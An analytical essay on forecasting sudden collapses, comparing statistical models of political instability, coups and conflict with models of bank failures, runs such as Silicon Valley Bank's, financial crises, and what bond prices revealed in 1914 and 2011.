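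Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh since 2009 and had won a fourth consecutive term in January 2024. Students began protesting after a court ruling reserved 30% of government jobs for the descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. The police and ruling-party supporters attacked the students. On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the quota to 5%, which met most of the original demand. By then the protesters were mainly angry about the killings, and they wanted Hasina to go. The UN office estimates that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces.

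The army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, had taken his post only in June and was related to Hasina by marriage. At a meeting he held on 3 August, junior officers said they did not want to shoot protesters. The next evening Hasina and her security chiefs agreed on a plan for the army, border guards and police to stop a march on the capital. On the morning of 5 August most of the soldiers and border guards let the marchers through. Officials told the investigators that the army had not deployed the troops it had promised. Hasina left for India by helicopter that day.

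Hasina was better placed than almost anyone to know whether the army would obey, but she seems to have found out only when the crowds were already moving. An outsider who had heard about the officers' meeting on 3 August would have had two days' warning.

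## Statistical models of political instability

Statistical models rank countries by their risk of instability using public information, such as infant mortality rates and whether neighbouring countries are at war. They don't need private information that few forecasters have, such as what junior officers tell an army chief. The best known is the one that Goldstone and colleagues built for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force.

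### What counts as instability

Goldstone and colleagues first listed the episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. Three kinds of event counted:

- Civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in all and at least 100 a year. The onset is the first year with 100 deaths.
- "Adverse regime changes", which are mostly sharp moves away from democracy (a fall of six or more points within three years on a 21-point scale). They also include the collapse of central authority, as in Somalia, radical revolutions, as in Iran, and the contested breakup of a state, as in the Soviet Union.
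- Genocides and mass killings of political opponents by a state or its agents.

The researchers merged events that overlapped or came less than five years apart, which left 141 episodes.

These rules leave out many sudden collapses. A dictatorship that gives way to democracy with fewer than 1,000 deaths does not count, so Romania's revolution of 1989 is on the list but East Germany's is not. A model can only learn to forecast the kinds of events its builders chose, and for this one those were mainly violence and the loss of democracy.

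### Four variables

Goldstone and colleagues had usable data for 117 onsets, each with three matched controls. They tried many variables and kept four, all measured two years before the onset. The most important was regime type, which depends on how openly people compete for the top office and how freely they can take part in politics. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with "factionalism", meaning winner-take-all competition between polarised blocs, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup.

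| Condition two years earlier | Compared with | Odds of instability multiply by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 | 14–101 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5–16 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2–18 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7–10 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 | 2.9–15 |
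| Major conflict in four or more neighbouring states | In fewer than four | 22 | 3.4–142 |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 | 1.1–3.5 |

The model turns these conditions into a score, s, for each country. Within a matched group of four, the probability that country 1 is the one that became unstable is

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄).

Suppose a group contains one partial democracy with factionalism and three full autocracies, all alike in other respects. The partial democracy has a weight of 37 and each autocracy a weight of 1, so the probability that the partial democracy is the one that became unstable is 37/40, or about 93%. This is so high partly because the formula assumes that exactly one of the four countries became unstable.

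The researchers set the cutoff so that the model's error rate was about the same for onsets and stable cases, and it classified just over 80% of each correctly. With variables from an earlier model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin, such as income, population and mountainous terrain, accuracy was about 71% on the same data. Neural networks were not substantially more accurate than the simple model.

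The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the measure of factionalism partly reflects low-level violence, so the model might be using the early stages of a conflict to predict that conflict. Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of protest and violence. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which answers most of the objection. Even so, judging whether a country's politics is factional is less clear-cut than counting infant deaths.

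### From the matched sample to the whole world

In the matched sample, where a quarter of the cases became unstable, 87% of the tenth that the model rated riskiest had an onset of instability two years later. When the researchers ran the model on every eligible country for 1995–2004, it ranked countries just as well, but that share was only about 11% because onsets were much rarer.

The 1995–2004 test was also not fully independent. The hypothetical analyst of 1994 estimated the weights from past data only, but the researchers had chosen the variables using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. The other four onsets came from a later update. The model placed three of them in the riskiest fifth, which is encouraging, though four cases are very few.

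*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) retested the model over other periods. Its predictive power varied widely and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it. The model did relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

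Risk factors for instability could predict less well over time for several reasons. When the Cold War ended, many weak governments lost a superpower's support at about the same time as foreign donors pressed them to hold elections. In the 1990s, "partial democracy" may therefore have partly indicated that a country had just lost its patron, and it would have become less informative as that shock passed. The typical crisis can also change. A model that treats full autocracies as safe will do badly when crowds start to bring them down. Governments and donors also respond to what they learn, so a country with a well-known risk factor may get more help. Nobody has shown how much each of these contributed.

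Some of the variation is probably luck, because a decade has only about twenty onsets. A hit rate of 18 out of 21 is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 97%. A forecaster in 2005 who expected the model to keep catching 86% of onsets was relying on its record with only 21 onsets, even though the data covered 1,246 country-years.

### Where Tunisia and Egypt ranked

Several organisations had published rankings of unstable states before the Arab uprisings, which specialists on the region also failed to foresee. *Estimating State Instability* (Margolis 2012), an article in the CIA's journal, collected four countries' positions in these rankings, where a higher number means a more stable country.

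| Index and latest year before 2011 | Tunisia | Egypt | Libya | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed States Index, 2010 | 118 | 49 | 111 | 48 |
| State Fragility Index, 2009 | 100 | 48 | 100 | 75 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit, 2009 | 134 | 106 | 137 | 94 |
| Index of State Weakness, 2008 | 112 | 78 | 86 | 59 |

Some of the rankings were also moving the wrong way, towards lower risk. Egypt went from 36th on the Failed States Index in 2007 to 49th in 2010, and Tunisia went from 67th to 134th on the Economist Intelligence Unit's list between 2007 and 2009. An Egyptian researcher pointed out in Daily News Egypt's *Egypt ranks 49 on failed states index* that a country's rank can improve just because other countries get worse. The publisher of the Failed States Index also warned that its ratings measure vulnerability and do not necessarily forecast when a state will collapse. That is a fair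 defence, but it gives a government little reason to consult the ranking.

In *Peace and Conflict 2010*, Hewitt, Wilkenfeld and Gurr ranked 162 countries by their forecast risk of instability in 2008–2010, using the task force's definition and five variables, including infant mortality, openness to trade and war in neighbouring countries. Neither Tunisia nor Egypt was among the 25 countries at highest risk. Afghanistan ranked first, with 38.9 times the average risk for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That average was 0.7%, so even Afghanistan had only about a 27% chance of a new onset of instability within three years.

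The forecast period ended two weeks before Ben Ali fled Tunisia, so the forecast was not strictly wrong about the country. His fall might not have counted as instability anyway, because the uprising killed about 300 people and led to free elections, and the task force's rules exclude changes of that kind. The model was therefore not designed for someone who wanted to know whether an ally's government would survive.

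A demographic model came closer. *Life Begins After 25* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2012) recalls a forecast from March 2008 that one or perhaps two North African countries would become stable liberal democracies by 2020. The forecast was based on the idea that democracy is more likely to last once a population is no longer so young. Tunisia did become a democracy, but its stability now looks doubtful because its president suspended parliament in July 2021. The forecast allowed twelve years for the change and did not predict that a revolution would bring it about, so it was of little help in anticipating the events of 2011.

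Margolis also complains that leaders don't need a complex model to know that Somalia is fragile. The models also give a probability without describing what would follow, so governments warned of "instability" in Libya would not have known whether to prepare for a coup, a crackdown or a civil war.

### The food-price threshold

The variables in structural models change slowly, so they are little help in predicting timing. Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011), in *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa*, used a faster-moving measure, the food price index of the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization. In 2008, when prices peaked, there were more than 60 food riots in 30 countries. Prices peaked again around the start of 2011, as the Arab uprisings spread. The researchers concluded that riots become likely when the index is above 210. They argue that people tolerate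 even a cruel government while it provides basic security, but that once people cannot afford food, any incident can set off mass protest.

On 13 December 2010 they also sent the US government a report that identified a risk of unrest and political instability from food prices. Four days later, Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in Tunisia. The report deserves some credit for identifying a cause of unrest in advance. But the close timing was a coincidence, because the theory could not have predicted what he would do that week.

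The threshold rests on very few events. Lagi and colleagues chose 210 after seeing when the riots happened, then tested whether riots cluster above it. The test (p < 10⁻⁷) treats the riots as independent, although most came in two bursts. Several riots happened at lower prices. The researchers attribute those in Burundi, Somalia and India to local causes, and describe those in Mauritania and Mozambique as early effects of rising prices. Each explanation may be true, but explaining every exception separately makes the threshold hard to refute.

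They also report a more cautious test, which treats the whole wave of Arab uprisings as one event. The probability that it would fall by chance in a period of such high prices is then just under 6%, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. With only one event, this probability is the share of time that prices were that high, or about 15 of the 257 months from January 1990 to May 2011. Anything else that peaked at the end of those two decades, such as the number of Arabs on Facebook, would have given much the same result. Counting each country as independent gives a far more impressive result, but the uprisings were not independent, because Egyptians had watched Tunisians succeed.

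A global price also cannot show which government is in danger. Prices passed the threshold in 2008 too, but both Ben Ali and Mubarak stayed in power.

Later food prices offer a better test of the threshold. The paper extended the underlying trend and projected that it would cross the threshold for good in 2012 or 2013, bringing persistent and growing unrest. Instead, prices stayed near the threshold for about three years and then fell well below it. In early 2022 they rose above their 2011 peak. That July, protesters drove out the president of Sri Lanka, which had also run out of foreign currency, but no wave of revolutions followed. Expensive food probably makes unrest more likely and may have influenced the timing in 2011, but there is little support for the specific threshold of 210.

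### Forecasting coups

Coups are rarer than riots, and the people who plan them keep them secret. Between March 2001 and March 2014 there were only 45 irregular changes of leader worldwide, through coups, revolts or other breaches of the rules. Across up to 168 countries, that is about one in every 590 country-months.

The task force sponsored forecasts of these events too. One forecast combined several models on different themes and gave more weight to those with better records. For April to September 2014, it put Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand among the countries at highest risk. The Thai army seized power on 22 May. Yemen's rebels entered the capital in September, but the president did not resign until January 2015. One clear success in five is more than random selection would usually produce. At the usual rate, fewer than two such events would occur worldwide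 in six months, and five countries picked at random would include one of them only about one time in twenty.

Most of the five were already in the news, so the forecast may not have surprised anyone who followed them. A forecast also needs accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking. Between August 2020 and August 2023, soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among others. A model fitted to the quieter 2010s could have ranked these countries correctly and still given them all probabilities that were too low.

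### Wars that continue and wars that begin

A forecaster can score well by repeating last year's list of countries at war. If 30 of 160 countries are at war one year, and 27 of those and three others are at war the next, the repeated list is right about 154 countries, or 96%, but predicts no new wars. Any model gets credit for this kind of repetition when continuing and new conflicts are scored together. Goldstone and colleagues left out countries with ongoing instability, so their 80% was harder to achieve than many higher scores.

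New outbreaks of conflict are often earlier wars restarting. Hewitt and colleagues found that of the 39 conflicts that became active in the decade before *Peace and Conflict 2010*, 31 were recurrences and only eight involved new opponents and new issues. This is why Mueller and Rauh's model did much worse on countries that had long been at peace.

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run the leading public system, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS). It publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead for countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. It combines many models that use data on past violence, politics, society and geography.

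Most of ViEWS's skill seems to come from data on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a much simpler model that uses only this data. Over a 36-month forecasting period, it beat a ViEWS model that used every type of data, and only the best ViEWS combination did marginally better. The simple model had an AUC of 0.93 but an average precision of 0.27. Average precision summarises the share of warnings that are correct across all possible cutoffs, so a model can rank places very well and still raise many false alarms.

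*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares two forecasts of deaths along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The ViEWS forecast was close to a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many, so at most 37% of its warnings could have been correct. ShapeFinder, a rival model that searches for similar patterns of past violence, marked eight squares. That is close to the actual number, but they may not have been the right squares. The example comes from research promoting ShapeFinder, so it may make that model look better than it is.

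Unarmed uprisings remain harder to forecast than wars. Researchers trained several machine-learning methods on data from 1995–2008 and tested them on the next four years. The best AUC was 0.98 for armed campaigns and 0.83 for unarmed ones. The models forecast whether a campaign would be under way in a given year, so each correct prediction that a decade-old war would continue counted as a success. Unarmed campaigns usually end much sooner, so they provide fewer of these easy cases.

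## Bank failures and bank runs

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers 5,120 bank failures, compared with the 117 onsets of instability that Goldstone and colleagues used to build their model. It draws on the accounts of 37,361 US banks from 1863 to 2024, a total that counts about 3,700 banks twice because the data come in two parts. The first part covers banks with a federal charter up to 1941, and the second covers all commercial banks from 1959.

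Before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, depositors in a failed bank lost about a third of their money on average, so they had good reason to run. Data from that period can help show whether runs destroyed healthy banks. Modern data are less useful for this because insured depositors seldom run.

A bank counts as failed if the authorities appointed a receiver for it or, in the modern data, closed it and transferred its deposits to another bank. This excludes banks that stopped paying out during a panic and then reopened.

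### What goes into the model

The model needs only a few figures, nearly all of them from published accounts:

- Solvency, which means having assets worth more than debts. Early banks did not publish their income, so for the years before 1935 the researchers used the share of a bank's capital that came from past profits. For modern banks they used net income divided by assets.
- Noncore funding, which is money that costs more than ordinary deposits and whose lenders watch risk more closely. Before 1935 this meant borrowing other than deposits. In the modern data it also includes time deposits, which customers agree to leave for a fixed period.
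- The growth of the bank's assets over the previous three years.
- The bank's age, and the growth and inflation of the national economy.

Noncore funding can be a symptom of a bank's trouble as well as a cause, since a bank that is losing money often has to borrow wherever it can. It helps forecast failure either way. In both periods, banks in the worst 5% on both solvency and noncore funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years, compared with an average of 2.5% in the older period and 1% in the modern one.

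Failing banks also tended to grow quickly before they shrank. Their assets rose by 34%, adjusted for inflation, from ten years to three years before failure, mostly because they made more loans. Some of those loans then went bad.

Correia and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to the first ten years of data and forecasting the next year's failures. They then added a year of data and repeated this to the end of the record. The forecasts used no later data, but the researchers, like Goldstone and colleagues, chose the variables knowing the whole history. The table gives the AUC from these tests. The three rows for shorter periods come from more detailed models, one for each period.

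| Period | Failure within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863–1934 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 1863–1904 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 1914–1928 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 1929–1934 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 1959–2024 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Forecasts of modern bank failures score very high, partly because banks' accounting has improved. Another reason is that supervisors now decide when most failing banks close, and they are often slow. A failure is easy to forecast when the bank stays open for two years after its losses appear in its accounts. After the 2008 crisis, for example, the failure rate did not peak until 2010.

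Even a model with an AUC of 0.95 produces many false alarms, because only about 0.34% of modern banks fail in a given year. The next table applies the precision formula to the results of the model fitted to all the modern data.

| Warn if the risk of failure within a year exceeds | Failures caught | Survivors wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 14.4% | 2% |
| 2% | 89% | 5.5% | 5% |
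| 5% | 74% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 51% | 0.4% | 30% |

A supervisor could use the loosest cutoff to decide which banks to inspect first, but could hardly close a bank because of a warning that is wrong 49 times in 50.

The individual forecasts also add up to a forecast of how many banks will fail each year. In the modern period these totals account for 81% of the variation in the actual failure rate. Before 1935 they account for only 38%, mainly because many more banks failed in the Depression than the model predicted.

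### Did runs kill healthy banks?

In the Diamond–Dybvig model, a run can destroy a sound bank simply because depositors expect a run. If this were common, the financial statements of banks that failed after runs should have looked much like those of banks that survived.

Correia and colleagues count a failure as involving a run if the bank lost more than 7.5% of its deposits between its last accounts and its closure. Well over half of the failures from 1880 to 1934 meet this test. The model forecast these failures almost as well as failures in general, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.85. This is strong evidence against random runs as a common cause of failure, but weaker evidence against the global-game version of the theory, in which panics bring down banks that are weak but could still have paid everyone.

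To separate weak banks from insolvent ones, Correia, Luck and Verner looked at how much money receivers recovered. On average, a failed bank's assets eventually covered only 75% of its debts, according to their review of the field, *Bank Failures* (2026). But failure itself may have destroyed some of the bank's value, because a banker who knows the borrowers may collect more from them than a receiver can, and a working bank is worth something beyond its loans and bonds.

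Call the share of debts that the assets covered c, the share of asset value lost in receivership ρ, and the extra value of a working bank v, as a fraction of its assets. The bank was insolvent even without the run if

c × (1 + v) / (1 − ρ) < 1.

With c at the average of 0.75 and nothing lost through failure, the left side is 0.75, so the bank was insolvent. If ρ and v are both 10%, the left side rises to 0.92, which still means insolvency. If both are 20%, it is 1.13, and the bank could have survived without the run.

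Neither ρ nor v can be observed, so Correia and colleagues tried a range of values.

| Assumed value of both ρ and v | Runs on solvent banks, as a share of all failures | As a share of failures with runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 8% | 12% |
| 5% | 13% | 21% |
| 10% | 22% | 37% |

They emphasise the middle column and conclude that such cases were a modest share of failures. The right-hand column, which follows from their appendix, is more relevant for judging the effects of runs. On the most generous of these assumptions, more than a third of the banks that failed after a run might have survived without it. The published abstract includes the caveat that most failed banks with runs were insolvent "barring large value destruction of receiverships".

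Receivers probably wasted little, because they needed a court's approval to sell assets and often held them for years to avoid selling at low prices. But many of these banks failed during the Depression, so what receivers recovered after holding assets for years also depended on how the slump developed. If the wave of failures deepened the slump, it lowered recoveries everywhere, and some banks may look more insolvent in hindsight than they were on the day they closed.

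Bank examiners at the time blamed runs for less than 2% of the failures they classified. But their records are incomplete for 1929–31 and missing for 1932 and 1933, and the panic view is most plausible for those years.

### What a run adds

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that runs had brought down many sound banks in the Depression. Friedman's best-known example was the Bank of United States, which failed in December 1930 and which he called a "perfectly good bank". Later historians found that it had grown recklessly, lent heavily on property in a falling market, and hidden its weakness through fraud. *Bank Failures* recounts that examiners had known about these problems well before the bank failed.

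Studying only failures leaves out the banks that survived a run. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used large language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks from 1863 to 1934. Most of these runs did not end in failure. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did. The paper also identifies 53 runs that began with a false rumour or a misunderstanding. Only 11% of these banks failed, and the ones that did were weak or fraudulent. Strong banks survived by displaying cash, borrowing from other banks, raising money from their owners, or suspending payments while examiners checked the books.

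Runs were harder to predict from a bank's accounts than failures were. They became more likely after the stock market fell, local businesses failed, or another bank in the same city suffered a run.

The accounts are also little help in predicting when a bank will fail. A 27% chance of failure within three years, spread evenly, is about 0.2% per week. *Failing Banks* suggests that many failures before 1935 needed both insolvency and a run, and that the run often determined when the bank closed. In the terms used for states, the losses were the fundamentals and the run was the trigger.

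Depositors often missed warnings that were available to them. Using more detailed models for each period, the researchers calculated that about a third of the banks that failed before 1935 had a risk above 40% of failing within three years, judging by their last accounts. The model works partly because depositors were inattentive. If they had done this calculation and withdrawn their money at once, the banks would have failed earlier and with less warning. However, 23% of the failed banks had shown a risk of less than 1% for the coming year, so their accounts gave almost no warning.

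Runs still did damage. Deposits and loans at banks that survived a run shrank by about 7% of the bank's earlier assets, and the effect lasted more than four years, though it was small at strong banks. Emergency loans also saved some banks in the Depression, so not every troubled bank was beyond help. The Atlanta and St Louis branches of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had different policies on emergency lending, and the boundary between their territories runs through Mississippi. Gary Richardson and William Troost compared banks on either side of it. Fewer banks suspended business on the Atlanta side, where the Federal Reserve lent more freely, and the local economy recovered faster.

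### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. In testimony, the Federal Reserve (2023) said that much of the growth came from deposits too large to be fully insured, and that the bank put most of this money into bonds it intended to hold until they matured. Accounting rules let a bank record such bonds at roughly what it paid for them, even if their market price has fallen.

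Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and the bonds lost value. In its year-end accounts, SVB disclosed that the bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value. Its total capital was about $16 billion, so anyone reading the accounts could see that having to sell the bonds would wipe out almost all of it.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and wanted to raise more than $2 billion from investors. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, but regulators closed it that morning. In 2008, customers withdrew about $17 billion from Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, in the ten days before it closed. SVB's customers could move money by phone, and many belonged to the same small circle of investors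 and founders, who were telling one another to withdraw their money.

Whether SVB was insolvent before the run depends on what its depositors would have done. If they had stayed and accepted low interest, the bonds would eventually have paid in full, but if they left, the bank had to sell the bonds at a loss it could not afford. SVB therefore resembled the weak bank in the global-game model.

The model in *Failing Banks* would probably have missed SVB. It measures a modern bank's solvency by reported profit, and SVB reported a profit of about 0.8% of its assets for 2022. Its noncore funding was only about 12% of assets, against an average of 36% in the modern data. On these figures, leaving the bank's age aside, the published coefficients give SVB a slightly lower risk of failing within a year than the average bank. Correia and colleagues count the failures of March 2023 as support for their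 view, because the banks had lost heavily on long-term bonds. This is a fair explanation of the failures, but the loss was in a note to the accounts, not in the profit figure that the model uses.

Supervisors had noticed many problems at SVB, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2021 they found serious weaknesses in its plans for a cash shortage but still rated its liquidity as satisfactory. In three successive years they also noticed problems with how it measured interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on this until November 2022. They were still downgrading the bank's rating for interest-rate risk when it failed.

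The Federal Reserve's own review (2023) concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they found. One reason it gave was that SVB had moved in 2021 to the group of larger banks, where a new team needed time to get to know it. Another was that policy had shifted towards lighter supervision, and staff said they felt they had to gather more evidence before acting. The review also partly blamed the loosening of rules for medium-sized banks that followed a 2018 law. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputes this and gives more weight to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises. The two explanations are compatible, since rising rates caused the losses and stricter rules might have made the bank hold more capital against them.

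Investors gave mixed signals about SVB. Its share price fell by about two-thirds in 2022, when technology shares were also falling. It then rose by about 16% between New Year and 8 March, and fell by 60% the next day. Someone watching the price in the final weeks would have thought the danger was receding. Some short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, noticed the danger. The investor William Martin publicly pointed out the size of the bond losses in January, and the *Financial Times* reported in February that SVB was attracting short sellers.

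The rating agency Moody's rated SVB's parent company A3, a fairly safe grade, until the evening of 8 March, when it cut the rating by one step. The cut came too late to warn anyone, but Reuters reported that Moody's had told the bank the week before that a downgrade might be coming. SVB arranged the bond sale and the share issue partly to limit the damage from a downgrade, and announcing them started the run.

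Bond losses alone would also have raised many false alarms. Two days before SVB's announcement, the head of the federal deposit insurer said that US banks had about $620 billion in unrealised losses. Most of those banks survived. SVB was unusual in having both losses nearly as large as its capital and roughly nine-tenths of its deposits above the insurance limit. *Bank Failures* reviews research that found runs on 22 banks that month, with weaker banks more likely to suffer one. Only two of the 22 closed within days, so predicting imminent failure for every bank facing a run would have been wrong in most cases.

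### Crises across a whole banking system

Forecasting a crisis in a whole country is harder. After Mexico's currency collapsed in 1994, economists built models to forecast currency crises, which are sudden, large falls in the value of a country's money. One model tracked about fifteen monthly indicators, such as exports and foreign reserves. Each indicator gave a signal when it passed a threshold the researchers had tuned on earlier crises, and a signal counted as correct if a crisis followed within two years.

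Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997, and the crisis spread across Asia. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo of the International Monetary Fund tested how well three models built before the crisis would have helped a forecaster in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts. The third, which used monthly indicators, did better than guessing, but it missed most crises and most of its alarms were false. All three had seemed promising on the data their builders had used.

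Later research predicted banking crises more successfully by looking for booms. Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022). They looked for three-year periods in which credit growth was in the top fifth of their data and growth in share or house prices was in the top third. After such a boom, the chance of a financial crisis within three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither credit nor prices had been growing fast.

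A warning with a 40% chance of being right is far better than most in this field, and it comes early enough for a regulator to make banks hold more capital. But the AUC is only about 0.74, according to Correia and colleagues, because most warnings are false alarms and some crises arrive without a boom. The evidence is also thinner than 42 countries and 67 years suggest, because many of the crises began together in 2007 and 2008. They are therefore not independent tests, much as the Arab uprisings were not independent tests of the food-price threshold.

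Some banking crises involve no run. Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong studied 46 countries since 1870 and identified "quiet crises", in which banks lost much of their value but depositors did not panic. *Bank Failures* reports that lending and output still fell severely. Watching only for runs would have missed these crises, which the researchers found from sharp falls in bank share prices.

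### Why banks are easier to forecast than regimes

The number of cases is probably the most important difference. Thousands of banks have failed, so researchers can test a model on several separate periods, while political instability has only about twenty onsets in a decade. Financial crises help to confirm this, because they involve the same banks and much of the same accounting data, but only a few dozen have occurred, and the AUC for forecasting them is usually between 0.65 and 0.75.

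Banks also fail on a definite date, when a receiver or regulator takes over, so researchers rarely need to argue about whether a bank failed. When they study regimes, they must first decide whether a change of ruler, such as Tunisia's in 2011 or Algeria's in 2019, counts as a collapse.

Finally, banks have to publish standardized accounts, now every quarter, and can face penalties for falsifying them. These accounts are imperfect, as SVB's show, but they measure something close to what makes a bank fail. For a regime, the nearest equivalent would be a regular count of the officers willing to fire on a crowd. No government publishes such a count, and Sheikh Hasina does not seem to have had one even for her own army.

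## Market prices, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

People who lend to a government have a reason to guess how secure it is, even though nobody publishes a count of the officers who would fire on a crowd. The price of the government's bonds combines these guesses, and traders revise it every day with their own money at stake.

### From a price to a probability

Suppose that a safe one-year bond yields 3% and a riskier government's bond yields 7%. The difference of 4 percentage points is the spread. Suppose also that lenders would lose 60% of what the riskier government owes them if it defaulted. If they care only about the average return, the two bonds must pay the same on average, so

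1.07 × (1 − 0.6p) = 1.03,

where p is the chance of default within the year. This gives a p of 6.2%. A quicker method is to divide the spread by the loss, which gives 4/60, or 6.7%.

The true figure is probably lower, because most lenders want extra pay for taking a risk. If one of the four points is this premium, the quick method gives 5%. The size of the loss is also a guess. With a loss of 40% instead of 60%, the full four-point spread implies a default chance of 10%.

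Default and collapse are also different events. Greece imposed heavy losses on its bondholders in 2012 and remained a functioning democracy. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, and West Germany took over its debts. New rulers often repay what the old ones borrowed because they want to borrow too. A regime can therefore be close to falling while its bonds look fairly safe.

### 1914 and 1918

The summer of 1914 is a good test of investors' foresight, because three of the five governments in the table below fell within four and a half years. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June set off the crisis, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. The table's yields come from Ferguson (2008), *Earning from History?*, and a rising yield means a falling price.

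| Bond yield in 1914 (%) | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| France | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austria | 4.71 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

Only Austria's bonds gave any early sign. Their yield rose by 0.29 points in the week to 17 July 1914, before Austria sent Serbia its ultimatum. Russia's yield had not moved since early June. The earliest English-language report Ferguson found that the crisis might affect markets appeared in *The Times* on 22 July.

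Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, gives good evidence against another explanation for the calm prices, that investors thought a war likely but harmless to bonds. Most commentators expected a European war to cut bond prices sharply, and the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated a fall of 25 to 50%. Between 26 June and 24 July, the rise in Germany's yield was equivalent to a fall of about 1.3% in the price of a bond that pays interest for ever. If investors expected war to cut that price by 25%, this fall implies, roughly, that they had raised their estimate of the chance of war by only five percentage points, or by half as much if they expected a 50% cut.

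In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Chadefaux (2017) used government bond yields to study wars between 1816 and 2007 and found that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war. However, in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) ask whether a price swing after violence shows that investors had misjudged the risk. If investors correctly give a war a 10% chance and it happens, prices will still jump, so a single jump is weak evidence of misjudgment.

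Bond prices can give little warning that a regime is about to fall, as Russia's case shows. Landon-Lane and Oosterlinck (2005), in *Hope springs eternal… French bondholders and the Soviet Repudiation (1915-1919)*, looked for shocks to the price of a tsarist bond in Paris that the wider French market did not explain, and found no major one before the 1917 revolution. Bernal, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2008), in *Observing bailout expectations during a total eclipse of the sun*, offer a likely reason. The French and British governments were paying the interest on Russian bonds held in their own countries to help an ally at war, so bondholders had less reason to worry about the tsar.

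The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's debt on 8 February 1918. *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (Oosterlinck, 2004) reports that a widely held Russian bond still traded in Paris at 55% of its face value the next day. It never fell below 45% over the next two years, and it reached 62.5% in October 1919, when an anti-Bolshevik army was advancing on Moscow. Bondholders hoped that the Bolsheviks would lose the civil war, or that new states such as Poland would take on part of the debt. They also hoped for help from the French government, which had once repaid about half of what its citizens lost on repudiated Mexican bonds.

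None of these hopes came true. Economists call this a "peso problem", in which prices reflect an event that investors reasonably think possible but that never happens, so the prices can look irrational afterwards. A price of 55% is consistent with either a 55% chance of full repayment or the certainty of getting 55% back. Trading was also so thin at times that some recorded prices may mean little.

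Wartime controls stopped investors from moving bonds between Paris and London, which let Bernal and colleagues separate some of the hopes behind bond prices. Before the repudiation, a 1909 Russian bond cost about the same in both cities. Afterwards it cost about 6% more in Paris on average. The Bolsheviks' prospects were the same wherever the bond traded, so the gap probably reflected the better chance of a French rescue.

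### Egypt and Tunisia, 2011

By 2011 investors could also buy credit default swaps, which insure a bond against default for a yearly fee. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, and it converts to a probability in the same way as a spread. At the start of January 2011 the fee was 120 basis points for Tunisia and 237 for Egypt, according to Bloomberg's *Tunisia Revolt Spurs Surge in Region's Credit-Default Swaps* (2011). If investors lose 60% of what they are owed in a default, these fees imply a yearly default chance of 2% for Tunisia and 4% for Egypt. Investors thus treated Tunisia's debt as about half as risky as Egypt's, which may have been right even though Tunisia's president fled two weeks later.

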